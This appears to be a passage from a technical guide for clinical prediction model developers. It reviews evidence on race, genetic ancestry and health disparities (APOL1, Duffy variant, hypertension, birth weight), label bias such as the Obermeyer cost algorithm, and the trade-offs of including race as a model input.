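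*Neighborhood Deprivation, Race and Ethnicity, and Prostate Cancer Outcomes* (Wadhwa, Roscoe and colleagues, 2024) makes a closer comparison between 1,881 veterans treated in the Los Angeles VHA system and 47,580 other men with prostate cancer who lived in the same census tracts but received care elsewhere. The table gives the death rate of Black patients relative to White patients in each system.

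| Cause of death | VHA | Other care |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 0.90 (0.76 to 1.06) | 1.13 (1.04 to 1.24) |
| Prostate cancer | 1.13 (0.71 to 1.80) | 1.15 (1.05 to 1.25) |

The racial gap in deaths from any cause differed between the two systems by more than chance would easily explain. The gap in prostate cancer deaths did not, but only 113 of the veterans died of the disease, so the comparison could have missed a real difference. Living in a poorer neighbourhood was also associated with higher mortality under other care, but the researchers detected no such association in the VHA.

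Survival after diagnosis is only part of the disparity. Stock, Burns and colleagues (2024) followed more than 6.5 million male veterans in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Prostate Cancer Epidemiology Across Disease States*. In each year they studied, doctors diagnosed early prostate cancer in Black veterans at 2.1 to 2.5 times the rate in White veterans. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 Black men and 100 of every 10,000 White men develop the disease, and a tenth of the patients in each group die of it. Black men would then die of prostate cancer at twice the rate of White men, even though survival after diagnosis is equal. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Prostate Cancer Outcomes*, which covered 7.8 million veterans, likewise reports that the two groups responded equally well to treatment, while African American veterans had nearly twice the burden of metastatic disease.

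Equal access to care in middle age cannot undo earlier exposures, and differences in screening affect how many cancers doctors find. Genes may also matter, as Kleman and colleagues include prostate cancer in a short list of traits for which a few variants with large effects differ greatly in frequency between populations. But a biological difference between tumours does not necessarily affect survival. According to *Modeling the Effect of Treatments on Prostate Cancer-Specific Mortality*, one gene fusion is about twice as common in White patients' tumours as in Black patients', and most studies have found no significant association between it and survival.

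The evidence from veterans counts against a large inborn difference in how patients respond to treatment, but it doesn't explain why more Black men get prostate cancer. Equal access has not ended other disparities either. *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Mortality Across the Veterans Health Administration* found that Black men in the system still had higher mortality than White men, though the gap was smaller than in the general population.

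### Babies of African-born mothers

The comparisons so far held conditions roughly equal while ancestry differed. Migration makes it possible to compare people of similar ancestry who have lived in different conditions. *Differing Birth Weight among Infants of U.S.-Born Blacks, African-Born Blacks, and U.S.-Born Whites* (David and Collins, 1997) used Illinois birth certificates from 1980 to 1995.

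| Mother | Average birth weight | Babies under 2,500 grams |
|---|---|---|
| White, born in the US | 3,446 g | 4.3% |
| Black, born in Africa | 3,333 g | 7.1% |
| Black, born in the US | 3,089 g | 13.2% |

Babies of US-born Black mothers weighed 357 grams less on average than babies of White mothers, while babies of African-born mothers weighed 113 grams less. Most Black Americans have some European ancestry, so if African ancestry itself caused low birth weight, African-born mothers should have had the lightest babies.

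The main weakness is that the African women who migrated to Illinois were probably healthier and better educated than most women in their home countries. They also came from many parts of Africa, whereas most Black Americans' African ancestors came from the west and west-central regions.

Collins, Wu and David (2002) looked at the next generation in *Differing Intergenerational Birth Weights among the Descendants of US-born and Foreign-born Whites and African Americans in Illinois*. In White families, girls tended to weigh more at birth than their mothers had, but in families descended from African-born and Caribbean-born Black women, the girls weighed less. American conditions may have harmed the daughters of migrants, or the daughters may have been less exceptional than the women who had managed to migrate.

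Some researchers have kept a genetic explanation even when their data favoured an environmental one. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position* describes a disputed study by Van den Oord and Rowe, who found that environmental factors accounted for racial differences in birth weight but still suggested that unmeasured genetic factors might be responsible.

### Blood pressure from Nigeria to Chicago

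Doctors have often regarded people of African descent as prone to hypertension. Cooper, Rotimi and colleagues (1997) tested this in *The Prevalence of Hypertension in Seven Populations of West African Origin*. They used the same methods to measure blood pressure in about 10,000 adults in Nigeria, Cameroon, Jamaica, St Lucia, Barbados and the United States. Hypertension affected 16 percent of the West Africans, 26 percent of the Caribbean participants and 33 percent of the Americans. Body weight and salt intake also rose from West Africa to the Caribbean to the United States.

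In *An international comparative study of blood pressure in populations of European vs. African descent* (2005), Cooper, Wolf-Maier and colleagues added surveys of mostly White populations. Among populations of African descent, the share of adults with hypertension ranged from 14 percent in Nigeria to 44 percent in the United States. Among the mostly White populations, it ranged from 27 percent in the United States to 55 percent in Germany. A researcher with only the German and Nigerian figures might have concluded that Europeans were genetically prone to hypertension.

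This is good evidence that African ancestry does not by itself cause high blood pressure, and that living conditions can roughly triple how common it is. It is weaker evidence about the gap within the United States, because a population could have low blood pressure in rural Nigeria and still respond more strongly than others to an American diet. The surveys in the second paper also used somewhat different methods, although this is unlikely to explain a range from 14 to 55 percent.

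### A sound genetic case: APOL1 and kidney disease

Genetic explanations are most convincing when researchers can name the gene. *Association of Trypanolytic ApoL1 Variants with Kidney Disease in African Americans* (Genovese, Friedman and colleagues, 2010) links kidney disease to two variants of the gene APOL1, known as G1 and G2. APOL1 encodes a blood protein that kills trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. One type of the parasite has evolved resistance to the usual form of the protein. G1 and G2 produce forms that kill the resistant type, which probably explains why the variants became common in parts of Africa.

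People who inherit two of these variants, one from each parent, have a much higher risk of some kidney diseases. Genovese and colleagues found odds ratios of 10.5 for focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a scarring of the kidney's filters, and 7.3 for kidney failure attributed to hypertension. About 13 percent of Black Americans have two risk variants, and almost no White Americans do.

The risk of kidney disease follows the APOL1 variants, not the race label. Tzur, Rosset and colleagues found no such variants in their Ethiopian sample (*Missense mutations in the APOL1 gene are highly associated with end stage kidney disease risk*, 2010). Doctors had already noticed that Ethiopians with HIV seldom develop the kidney disease that the virus causes in many West Africans and Black Americans. Medical records in the United States could list all of these people as the same race.

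*Apolipoprotein L1 Gene Variants in Deceased Organ Donors Are Associated With Renal Allograft Failure* (Freedman et al., 2015) examined several hundred transplanted kidneys from Black donors. Kidneys from donors with two APOL1 risk variants failed at roughly twice the rate of the others. Because every donor was Black, a difference between donors' races could not have produced this result.

A drug trial also offers some support for a biological cause. *Inaxaplin for Proteinuric Kidney Disease in Persons with Two APOL1 Variants* (Egbuna et al., 2023) reports on patients with two risk variants who were given a drug that blocks the APOL1 protein. After 13 weeks, protein in the urine had fallen by nearly half among those who took the drug as directed. The trial had only 16 participants and no comparison group, so this is early evidence.

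APOL1 still does not explain the whole racial disparity. With the formula from the discussion of unmeasured factors, and treating the odds ratio of 7.3 as a risk ratio, the variants alone would produce a ratio of:

1 + 0.13 × (7.3 − 1) = 1.8

Black Americans develop kidney failure at three to four times the rate of White Americans. Even if the 7.3 figure applied to every kind of kidney failure, which it does not, other causes would have to double the risk again to produce this gap. Most people with two APOL1 risk variants never develop kidney failure, and researchers suspect that a second factor, such as an infection, often has to trigger it. APOL1 also does not justify the race term in older kidney function equations, because that term affected how a blood test was interpreted, not a person's risk of disease.

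### Low neutrophil counts

Healthy Black Americans have, on average, fewer neutrophils (white blood cells that fight bacteria) in their blood than White Americans. Researchers traced this difference by admixture mapping. In people with both African and European ancestry, they looked for a stretch of chromosome where African ancestry predicted low counts better than it did elsewhere in the genome. Employers and landlords can't see which ancestor supplied a particular stretch of DNA, so social treatment is unlikely to explain why ancestry there predicts low counts better.

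Reich, Nalls and colleagues (2009) identified the variant in *Reduced Neutrophil Count in People of African Descent Is Due To a Regulatory Variant in the Duffy Antigen Receptor for Chemokines Gene*. The variant stops red blood cells from producing a protein called the Duffy antigen. It protects people against a form of malaria because the parasite uses that protein to enter the cells. People with two copies of the variant also have fewer circulating neutrophils, but do not seem to get more infections.

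About two-thirds of Black Americans have two copies of the variant, as do many people in Yemen and Saudi Arabia. A doctor who does not know about the variant may order needless tests or withhold a drug because a healthy patient's count looks too low. Using a lower normal range for all Black patients would create a different error, because a low count could be a sign of disease in the third who don't have two copies, and the doctor might ignore it. Testing for the variant avoids both errors.

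### Different gene frequencies can give the same average risk

APOL1 and the Duffy variant are unusual because a single gene has a large effect. Most common diseases involve thousands of variants with tiny effects. Kleman and colleagues explain why, contrary to what people often assume, average genetic risk for such a disease need not differ between populations just because the disease is partly heritable and variant frequencies differ.

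Suppose a hypothetical trait depends on two genetic variants, and each copy of either variant adds one point. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so a variant's average contribution is twice its frequency.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of variant A | 80% | 20% |
| Frequency of variant B | 20% | 80% |
| Average points from A | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Average points from B | 0.4 | 1.6 |
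| Average total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The frequencies differ almost as much as they can, but the average genetic value is the same. With thousands of variants, some differences raise the trait in one population and others lower it. The averages differ greatly only if the differences tend to raise the trait in the same population.

Kleman and colleagues tested this by simulation. They split one population into two, let both evolve for 1,000 generations, and repeated this 100 times under each of three conditions. When selection did not affect the trait, differences in frequency accounted for 4.8 percent of the genetic variance on average. When selection pushed the populations towards different values, those differences accounted for 10.7 percent. When selection favoured the same value in both, the frequencies still diverged, but the average genetic values stayed close because the changes offset one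 another. For a given kind of trait, the size of the frequency differences did not predict the difference in average genetic value.

Populations may still differ in their average risk for a particular disease, because selection can push many variants in the same direction, as it did for skin colour. But a developer shouldn't expect racial groups to differ in risk just because risk variants differ in frequency between them.

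### Why ancestry correlations carry social confounding

Researchers can also measure ancestry directly and check whether, among people with both African and European ancestry, those with more African ancestry are more likely to have a disease. Kleman and colleagues reanalysed results for 8,311 such patients from a Philadelphia hospital system. Thirty diseases had a statistically significant correlation with ancestry, and 28 of these were more common in people with more African ancestry.

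If each disease were equally likely to differ in either direction, independently of the others, a result at least this lopsided in that direction would occur about once in two million times. Kleman and colleagues find this pattern hard to explain genetically. Chance changes in gene frequency should make some diseases more common and others less common, and there is little evidence that some human populations carry more harmful variants overall. A social disadvantage that affects many diseases at once would fit the pattern better.

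Ancestry correlates with social conditions even among people who identify as Black. Skin colour is related to ancestry, and darker skin may attract more discrimination. Black participants in All of Us also had more African ancestry on average in South Carolina than in California, so any disease that is more common in South Carolina for social reasons will tend to correlate with ancestry. Replacing a race variable with an ancestry percentage therefore does not remove the confounding.

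Researchers can reduce the problem by studying local ancestry, meaning the origin of each stretch of a person's chromosomes. This works well for finding a single strong variant, as in the Duffy case. Some methods instead add up the contributions of local ancestry across the genome to estimate how much of a trait it explains. Kleman and colleagues warn that this total reflects differences in gene frequency and can be above zero even when the average genetic values are equal.

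### Why polygenic scores do not settle the question

A polygenic score adds up a person's genetic variants, weighted by how strongly each one was associated with a disease in an earlier study. Comparing the average scores of two racial groups can be misleading because the weights can reflect social differences. Suppose a variant is slightly more common in a poor region, where people have more heart disease because they are poor. That variant may get a small positive weight as a result. One such error has little effect, but thousands can add up to a large false difference between groups.

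The scores also include only the variants that researchers have found, mostly in people of European ancestry, and the undiscovered ones might change the comparison. The genetic markers in a score often only lie near the causal variants, and their correlation with those variants is weaker in other populations. The scores are therefore less accurate for people whose ancestry is more distant from that of the original sample.

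A common remedy is calibration, which shifts and rescales scores according to ancestry so that different groups have comparable distributions. Kleman and colleagues tried a standard version on a score for skin pigmentation in 2,504 people from around the world. It removed all the differences between groups, even though skin colour is strongly heritable and does differ between them. Calibration can therefore hide real genetic differences as well as remove false ones.

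Better genetic data would not correct an inaccurate outcome measure. If one group is diagnosed later or referred less often, its recorded disease will differ from other groups' for reasons unrelated to genes, and any genetic study based on those records will contain the same error.

### The dispute over race as a guide to genetic risk

In March 2003 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two opposing articles on whether doctors and researchers should use race as a guide to genes. Burchard, Ziv and colleagues argued for doing so in *The Importance of Race and Ethnic Background in Biomedical Research and Clinical Practice*. Self-reported race corresponds fairly well to the continents where a person's ancestors lived, and some medically important variants differ in frequency between continents. Their examples included factor V Leiden, which promotes blood clots and is found mainly in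 people of European descent. They accepted that social factors also cause disparities, but feared that researchers who ignored race would go on studying mostly White people and miss variants that matter to everyone else.

Cooper, Kaufman and Ward replied in *Race and Genomics* that race had not proved useful for sorting genetic information about common diseases or drug responses. The clear examples were mostly rare single-gene disorders, and it was a mistake to generalise from them to hypertension or diabetes. Continental categories also combine populations that differ greatly. They warned that researchers who assume a genetic cause tend to stop looking for social ones.

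Both sides agreed that gene frequencies differ, but they disagreed about how much a doctor learns from a patient's race and whether the few well-understood variants are typical. Seven years later, researchers discovered APOL1 by studying Black Americans, which supports Burchard and colleagues' argument about research. But about 87 percent of Black Americans do not have the high-risk combination, so race is a poor substitute for testing for it, as Cooper and colleagues would have predicted.

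The debate has since moved beyond whether to use race or ignore it. In a 2018 newspaper essay, *How Genetics Is Changing Our Understanding of 'Race'*, the geneticist David Reich argued that people should expect genetic influences on many traits to differ between populations. Kleman and colleagues cite it as an example of the reasoning their simulations contradict. In *Race and Genetic Ancestry in Medicine* (2021), Borrell, Elhawary, Burchard and colleagues argued that researchers should keep collecting data on both race and genetic ancestry, because race reflects exposure to racism and ancestry can provide genetic information that race doesn't. The National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023) advised geneticists not to use race as a proxy for genetic variation.

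The reasons for including people of many ancestries in research remain strong. Inferring an individual's genes from their race has become harder to justify as genetic tests have become cheaper, but there is still some reason to do it when a variant matters, its frequency differs greatly between groups and no test is available.

### What would justify calling a race effect biological

A race term that survives adjustment, a correlation with ancestry and a difference in average polygenic scores are all reasons to investigate further, but none of them is enough. A developer who wants to describe a learned race effect as biological should be able to show that:

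- a specific variant or measured biological trait differs in frequency between the groups;
- laboratory or clinical evidence explains how it causes the disease;
- it predicts the disease among people of the same recorded race, and also in people of other races who have it;
- its frequency and effect are large enough to produce the race effect in the model, with any excess left unexplained;
- the race coefficient falls by about the expected amount when the model includes the variant or trait itself.

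## Check whether the training labels measure illness or access to care

The tests so far assume that the recorded outcome is correct. A disease usually enters a health record only if the person saw a doctor, the doctor looked for the disease and someone entered a diagnosis code. A label that depends on these steps partly measures access to care. Adding better social variables to the model will not correct the label, and a model that predicts the label accurately can still be wrong about who is ill.

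### How access gets into a record

*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30 percent of people in England with type 2 diabetes or hypertension have no diagnosis. It adds that ethnicity, sex and socioeconomic status can all affect how often doctors test a person. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from California, where autism diagnoses among Hispanic children fell after federal policies required hospitals to verify citizenship. Diagnoses probably fell because families stayed away rather than because fewer children were autistic.

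Unequal diagnosis can hide a disparity completely. In an invented example, 24 percent of group A and 16 percent of group B have diabetes. Doctors diagnose 60 percent of the cases in group A and 90 percent of those in group B, so 14.4 percent of each group has a diagnosis.

Recorded diabetes in group A: 0.24 × 60% = 14.4%

Recorded diabetes in group B: 0.16 × 90% = 14.4%

Diabetes is 1.5 times as common in group A as in group B, but a model trained on these records would have a race coefficient of zero because a larger share of group A's cases is undiagnosed. Testing the model on new records from the same clinics would not expose the error, because those records would be missing the same share of diagnoses. If doctors found only half the cases in group A, its recorded rate would be 12 percent and its members would look healthier than group B's. Records can also exaggerate a difference between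 groups when doctors who expect a disease in one group test its members more, find more of it and take the result as confirmation.

Health spending also depends on access to care. This may be one reason Dean and colleagues found that, in the most privileged neighbourhoods, spending was lower for Black adults than for equally healthy White adults.

Inputs have the same weakness. A short medical history may belong to a healthy person or to someone who rarely sees a doctor. Chen and colleagues cite research on laboratory tests in which variables describing the process of care predicted three-year survival better than those describing the patients' bodies. They also describe models that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for people with asthma, because the hospital had treated these patients more aggressively. So death is a label that partly reflects treatment, even though it is hard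 to miss.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) distinguishes label bias from having too few members of a group in the data. The two problems need different remedies. In the diabetes example, doubling the number of people from group A would leave the group's recorded rate at 14.4 percent.

### An algorithm that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case of a misleading label. It examines a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing care and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year.

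The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

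At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The algorithm nevertheless predicted its label, cost, well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A developer who checked the score only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

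This is because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower spending on surgery and specialists, but higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty keeps even insured people from care, for example through a lack of transport or time off work, and that race can also affect care more directly, through discrimination or mistrust. They cite a trial in which Black patients, randomly assigned to Black or White doctors, accepted more preventive care from Black doctors.

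The researchers then estimated how selection would change without this bias. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict, so the 46.5 percent figure does not show what retraining the algorithm on a better label would achieve.

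The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
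| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for the programme. The new group accounted for less of the hospital's spending but more of its patients' illness, so the new label is better if the programme is meant to help sick people.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Among patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Enrolling the same number of people based on predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share of Black patients to 29.2 percent.

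The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label. It comes from medical records, so if doctors underdiagnosed Black patients, the true difference in illness at a given score was larger than the study found. The programme's real aim is to help the patients who would benefit most from extra appointments, and they are not always the sickest.

### What has happened since

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to build on this in a later version of the algorithm.

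Change elsewhere seems to have been slower. In 2023 Obermeyer said in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias* that many of the algorithms used for this purpose still had the bias.

Researchers have since developed more detailed checks. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, re-examined the 2019 case using a public set of artificial records that imitate the original patients. They converted the cost-based score into a prediction of chronic illness and divided the records into "pockets" of patients who were alike in whatever predicts illness. Within each pocket they calculated two quantities:

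Local error = average of (predicted illness − actual illness)

Local gap = local error for Black patients − local error for White patients

The score showed no overall error because it predicted too little illness for the sickest third of the records and too much for the rest, and these errors cancelled out. Black patients were over-represented in the sickest third, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within that third.

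Fixing the first of these problems would require better predictions for very sick people of any race. The second is that the score erred differently for Black and White patients who were otherwise alike, as one would expect if the label depended on access to care. The audit used data based on patients from 2013 to 2015, so it does not show how well current commercial tools work.

### Patients' reports and doctors' grades

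An expert's judgment can also be a poor label. Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than White patients, even when radiologists grade their knees as equally damaged from X-rays. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, perhaps from stress. But the standard grading scale may also miss damage that matters in other people, because it dates from the 1950s and was based on White British patients.

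In a 2021 study, computer scientists and economists trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays from 2,877 Americans. The label was the pain each patient reported in that knee, on a 100-point scale. The researchers used X-rays from another 1,295 patients to compare the network's score with the radiologists' grade.

| Adjustment | Remaining gap in pain between Black and other patients | Share of the gap explained |
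|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

With the standard grade, more than nine-tenths of the gap seemed unrelated to visible damage. The X-rays contained information about much of it, but the grade did not record that information. A network trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would have been accurate when judged against those grades, but would have missed the same information.

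The network's score still predicted pain after adjustment for race, income and education, and within each racial group it predicted pain better than the grade did. This makes it less likely that the network was only recognising Black patients from their X-rays and predicting more pain for them. Networks trained on a racially mixed group explained on average 4.9 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did, while one trained on the same number of X-rays from a group with no Black patients explained 2.3 times as much.

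The choice of measure could affect which patients are considered for surgery. Under a rule that required both severe pain and a severe grade, 11 percent of Black patients' knees qualified. When the researchers replaced the grade with the network's score, 22 percent did. They had no data on whether these patients would have benefited from an operation.

The score explained only 16 percent of the variation in pain between individuals, compared with 10 percent for the grade, and the researchers could not identify the features it relied on. Heavy work, excess weight and untreated injuries can all cause damage inside the knee, so such damage is not necessarily inborn.

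### When one group's family history is less reliable

When the quality of medical records differs between racial groups, a race term can be useful for reasons unrelated to biology. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines this in colorectal cancer prediction. Having a parent or sibling with the disease raises a person's risk, but patients may not know their relatives' diagnoses, and doctors may not ask.

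The study followed 53,805 Black and 24,031 White adults from 12 southeastern states, most of whom joined through community health centres. Black participants had slightly more colorectal cancer over ten years (1.5 percent versus 1.3 percent), but fewer of them reported a family history of it (5.9 percent versus 8.4 percent). They were also more likely to say they did not know their family history.

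Zink and colleagues compared two models that both used standard risk factors such as age, family history and earlier screening. The second also included race and an interaction between race and family history. Its coefficients give the following odds of cancer, relative to White participants with no known family history.

| | No known family history | Family history reported |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 1.00 | 1.80 |
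| Black participants | 1.38 | 1.40 |

A reported family history predicted cancer in White participants but barely predicted it in Black participants. The model without race used a single odds ratio of 1.26 for family history, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. It also underpredicted cancer among Black participants overall.

Adding race raised the Black share of participants in the top half of predicted risk from 66.1 to 74.4 percent, so more Black people might be offered screening. But it barely improved how the model ranked individuals. The chance that the model gave a higher risk to a Black participant who developed cancer than to one who did not rose from 60.8 to 61.1 percent.

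This use of race is statistical because the interaction describes how well a person's reported family history predicts their risk. It does not imply that having a parent with cancer is biologically less dangerous for Black people. If researchers replaced the self-reports with cancer registry records for every relative, an interaction caused by poorly recorded family history should disappear, while one caused by biology should remain. The correction is also specific to the data, and would make predictions for Black patients worse in a clinic that recorded everyone's family history well.

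The study's evidence that family history was less informative for Black participants is stronger than its evidence about why. Missing reports alone would have a fairly small effect. Suppose a true family history multiplied everyone's risk by 1.74, the odds ratio among White participants in a simpler model, and two-thirds of Black participants who had a family history failed to report it. Black participants who reported one would still have about 1.6 times the risk of those who didn't. Their odds ratio in that model was 0.98 (interval 0.72 to 1.29), so something else probably contributed. Some people may have reported a cancer that their relative did not have, as Zink and colleagues acknowledge. People who know of a family history may also get more screening, which can prevent the disease.

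Missing reports explain even less of the higher risk among Black participants with no known family history. Zink and colleagues attribute that higher risk mainly to a combination of factors, including access to care, screening and the environment. Their main results held after they adjusted for education, income and insurance.

A developer could try replacing race with a direct measure of data quality, such as whether the patient knows both parents' medical histories or how many years of records the clinic holds. These measures would also help White patients with poor records. Zink and colleagues warn that including race may not help if the label is biased. In the version of the diabetes example where doctors found only half of group A's cases, a race term would lower group A's predicted risk even though group A has more disease. Developers should therefore check the label before they decide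 whether to include race.

### How to check a label

The first step is to write down the true target without mentioning the database. If the target is "people who will develop diabetes within five years," the label might be "people who will receive a diabetes code" in that time. The 2019 algorithm's target was the need for extra care, and its label was "total cost next year." Writing the two side by side would have made the difference plain.

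The next step is to list every stage a person must pass through to become a recorded case, and to estimate how often people in each group complete it, because small differences compound. If 90 percent of ill people in group B see a doctor and doctors test 80 percent of those, 72 percent of cases can enter the records. If the figures for group A are 80 and 60 percent, only 48 percent can.

The next step is to compare several candidate labels by group, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. An analyst can train a model for each label, record who scores above the cut-off, and then compare the groups on the other labels among people with the same score. If two labels lead to different conclusions about which group is sicker, at least one of them depends on something besides illness.

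The comparison is more convincing if one measure does not depend on access to care. A survey team can measure blood pressure in a random sample of residents, including people with no recent medical visits. If 40 percent of one group have hypertension in the survey and 24 percent have it in their medical records, doctors have found about 60 percent of the cases. Patients' own reports can serve the same purpose if researchers ask everyone. Laboratory results from medical records are less useful because they exist only for people whose clinicians ordered the test.

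Where no such measure exists, a developer can ask clinicians to review a sample of charts. Chen and colleagues note that a recorded diagnosis may be reliable even when a missing one doesn't reliably show that the patient is free of the disease. They add that some training methods allow for this by estimating how many cases the labels miss.

### Estimate the cases that unequal testing missed

For diseases that get steadily worse, the stage at diagnosis can also help reveal unequal testing. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues assume that severe symptoms eventually bring everyone to a doctor at a similar rate, but that groups differ in how often they get tested before then. Suppose an early case has a 10 percent chance of becoming severe in each period. If doctors test early cases at a rate of 10 percent per period, they will catch roughly half of them before they become severe. At 5 percent, they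 will catch about a third. A group with many late diagnoses has therefore probably had too little testing.

Their method uses this pattern in three steps:

1. It estimates how likely each undiagnosed person is to have the disease, given their risk factors and past tests.
2. It calculates how many more people would have a diagnosis if doctors had tested everyone as often as the best-monitored group.
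3. It adds that number of diagnoses to the training data, and the developer trains the prediction model on the corrected labels.

In simulated data, the true number of cases under equal testing in the under-tested group was 34 percent higher than a standard model predicted. After the correction, the difference was 2 percent. The team also applied the method to chronic kidney disease in British records, where patients with diabetes had about ten times the odds of getting a urine test for kidney damage. For patients without diabetes, the correction reduced the shortfall in predicted cases from 55 percent to 1 percent. Nobody can observe how many cases equal testing would have found in real patients, so this second result relies on the method's own estimates.

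The case study corrected for differences in testing by diabetes status. Using the method for race would require care because its simplest version assumes that the disease progresses at the same speed in every group. If poverty or poor treatment makes the disease progress faster in one group, that group will have more late diagnoses even with equal testing, and the method may add too many cases. In simulations that broke this assumption and others, the corrected model was still better calibrated than the standard one.

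### Estimate the effect of who is missing

Some people never enter the data at all, which is the selection problem described earlier for hospital patients. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, estimate how badly a model might perform once they are included. A developer needs individual census or registry data on a few variables that affect who gets into the dataset, such as income, and population averages for the rest. The bound is:

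Error in the population ≤ average over the dataset of (*w* × *φ* × error)

The weight *w* corrects for the variables in the census data. Suppose low-income people make up 10 percent of a hospital's patients but 30 percent of the local population, so each low-income patient gets a weight of 3. If the model's error is 0.20 for low-income people and 0.10 for everyone else, its average error is 0.11 in the hospital and 0.13 in the population.

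The factor *φ* allows for variables the developer knows less about, such as disability. It covers the worst case for how they relate to the model's inputs and the outcome, so the result is an upper bound. Liu and colleagues found that the bound was reasonably close to the true error in tests that included data from All of Us and a Boston hospital.

Reweighting needs at least a few people from every relevant group in the dataset, because it cannot represent a group that is absent. It also measures error against the recorded label. If the clinic has missed most of the diabetes among its low-income patients, counting each of those patients three times will repeat the mistake, so the developer has to correct the label first.

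## Decide whether race should be an input

After making the labels as sound as possible, a developer has to decide whether to include race as an input. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) report in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. Since 2019, medical societies have removed it from several, including the standard American equations for kidney function, heart disease risk and the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies reviewed their own calculators and kept race in them because they judged that removing it would be unfair to the underserved patients the change was meant to help.

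### The options in numbers

We can compare the options using the earlier example of the unreliable poverty flag. Of the 1,000 people in each group, 110 in group A and 65 in group B fall ill, and poverty is the only reason for the difference.

| Option | Risk if flagged | Risk if not flagged | Predicted cases, group A | Predicted cases, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep race | A 17.4%, B 11.6% | A 7.7%, B 5.5% | 110 | 65 |
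| Drop race | 15.5% | 6.5% | 96 | 79 |
| Average the groups equally | 14.5% | 6.6% | 93 | 79 |
| Replace race and the flag with accurate data on poverty | 20% if poor | 5% if not poor | 110 | 65 |

If the model keeps race as an input, it predicts the right number of cases in each group, because race stands in for the poverty that the flag missed. But it also gives a well-off member of group A without a flag a predicted risk of 7.7 percent, although the true risk is 5 percent. People may also mistake the race term for a biological effect.

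If the developer drops race, nobody can misread a race term, and two patients with the same flag get the same prediction. But the model then misses 14 of group A's 110 cases and predicts 14 too many in group B. Were and colleagues warn that removing race and doing nothing else can make a model less fair when race correlates with causes of illness that are missing from the data.

Averaging means fitting one formula that gives each group equal weight, whatever its share of the data. Lung specialists chose this option. Averaging makes little difference in the table because the groups are the same size. If group A made up only a tenth of the data, a model without race would predict 81 of its 110 cases, and equal weighting would raise that to 93. The drawback is that the predictions depend on which groups the developer counts, so splitting group B in two would change everyone's predicted risk.

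Replacing race with its measured causes is the only option in the table that makes predictions accurate for individuals as well as groups. It is also the hardest, because health records rarely contain the necessary data.

A developer can also keep race out of the formula but use it to check the results. The check would show that the model without race predicts 96 cases in group A when 110 occur. This check requires accurate race records and does not correct the error, but it is compatible with every row of the table.

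Were and colleagues also list more technical methods, such as altering the inputs until the groups look alike, or training the model on a transformed version of the data that hides race. These methods can discard clinical information. In the example, the methods would have to blur the poverty flag because it is more common in group A. Were and colleagues generally advise including race only if it makes the model fairer and the developer clearly understands what it represents in the data.

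### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

Calibration within groups means that a given score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group. If 100 members of group A and 100 members of group B all have a score of 20 percent, about 20 in each group should fall ill. Computer scientists also call this sufficiency, because once you know the score, knowing the person's race would add nothing to the prediction.

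Independence, or equal score distributions, means that each score is equally common in every group. If a quarter of group A has a high score, so does a quarter of group B. Knowing a person's score therefore doesn't help predict their race.

The two cannot both hold when the groups' true risks differ. A group's overall risk is an average over its scores:

group risk = Σ (share of the group with score *s*) × (actual risk at score *s*)

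Equal distributions make the first term the same in both groups, and calibration makes the second term the same. The two groups would then have the same overall risk, but in the example their risks are 11 and 6.5 percent.

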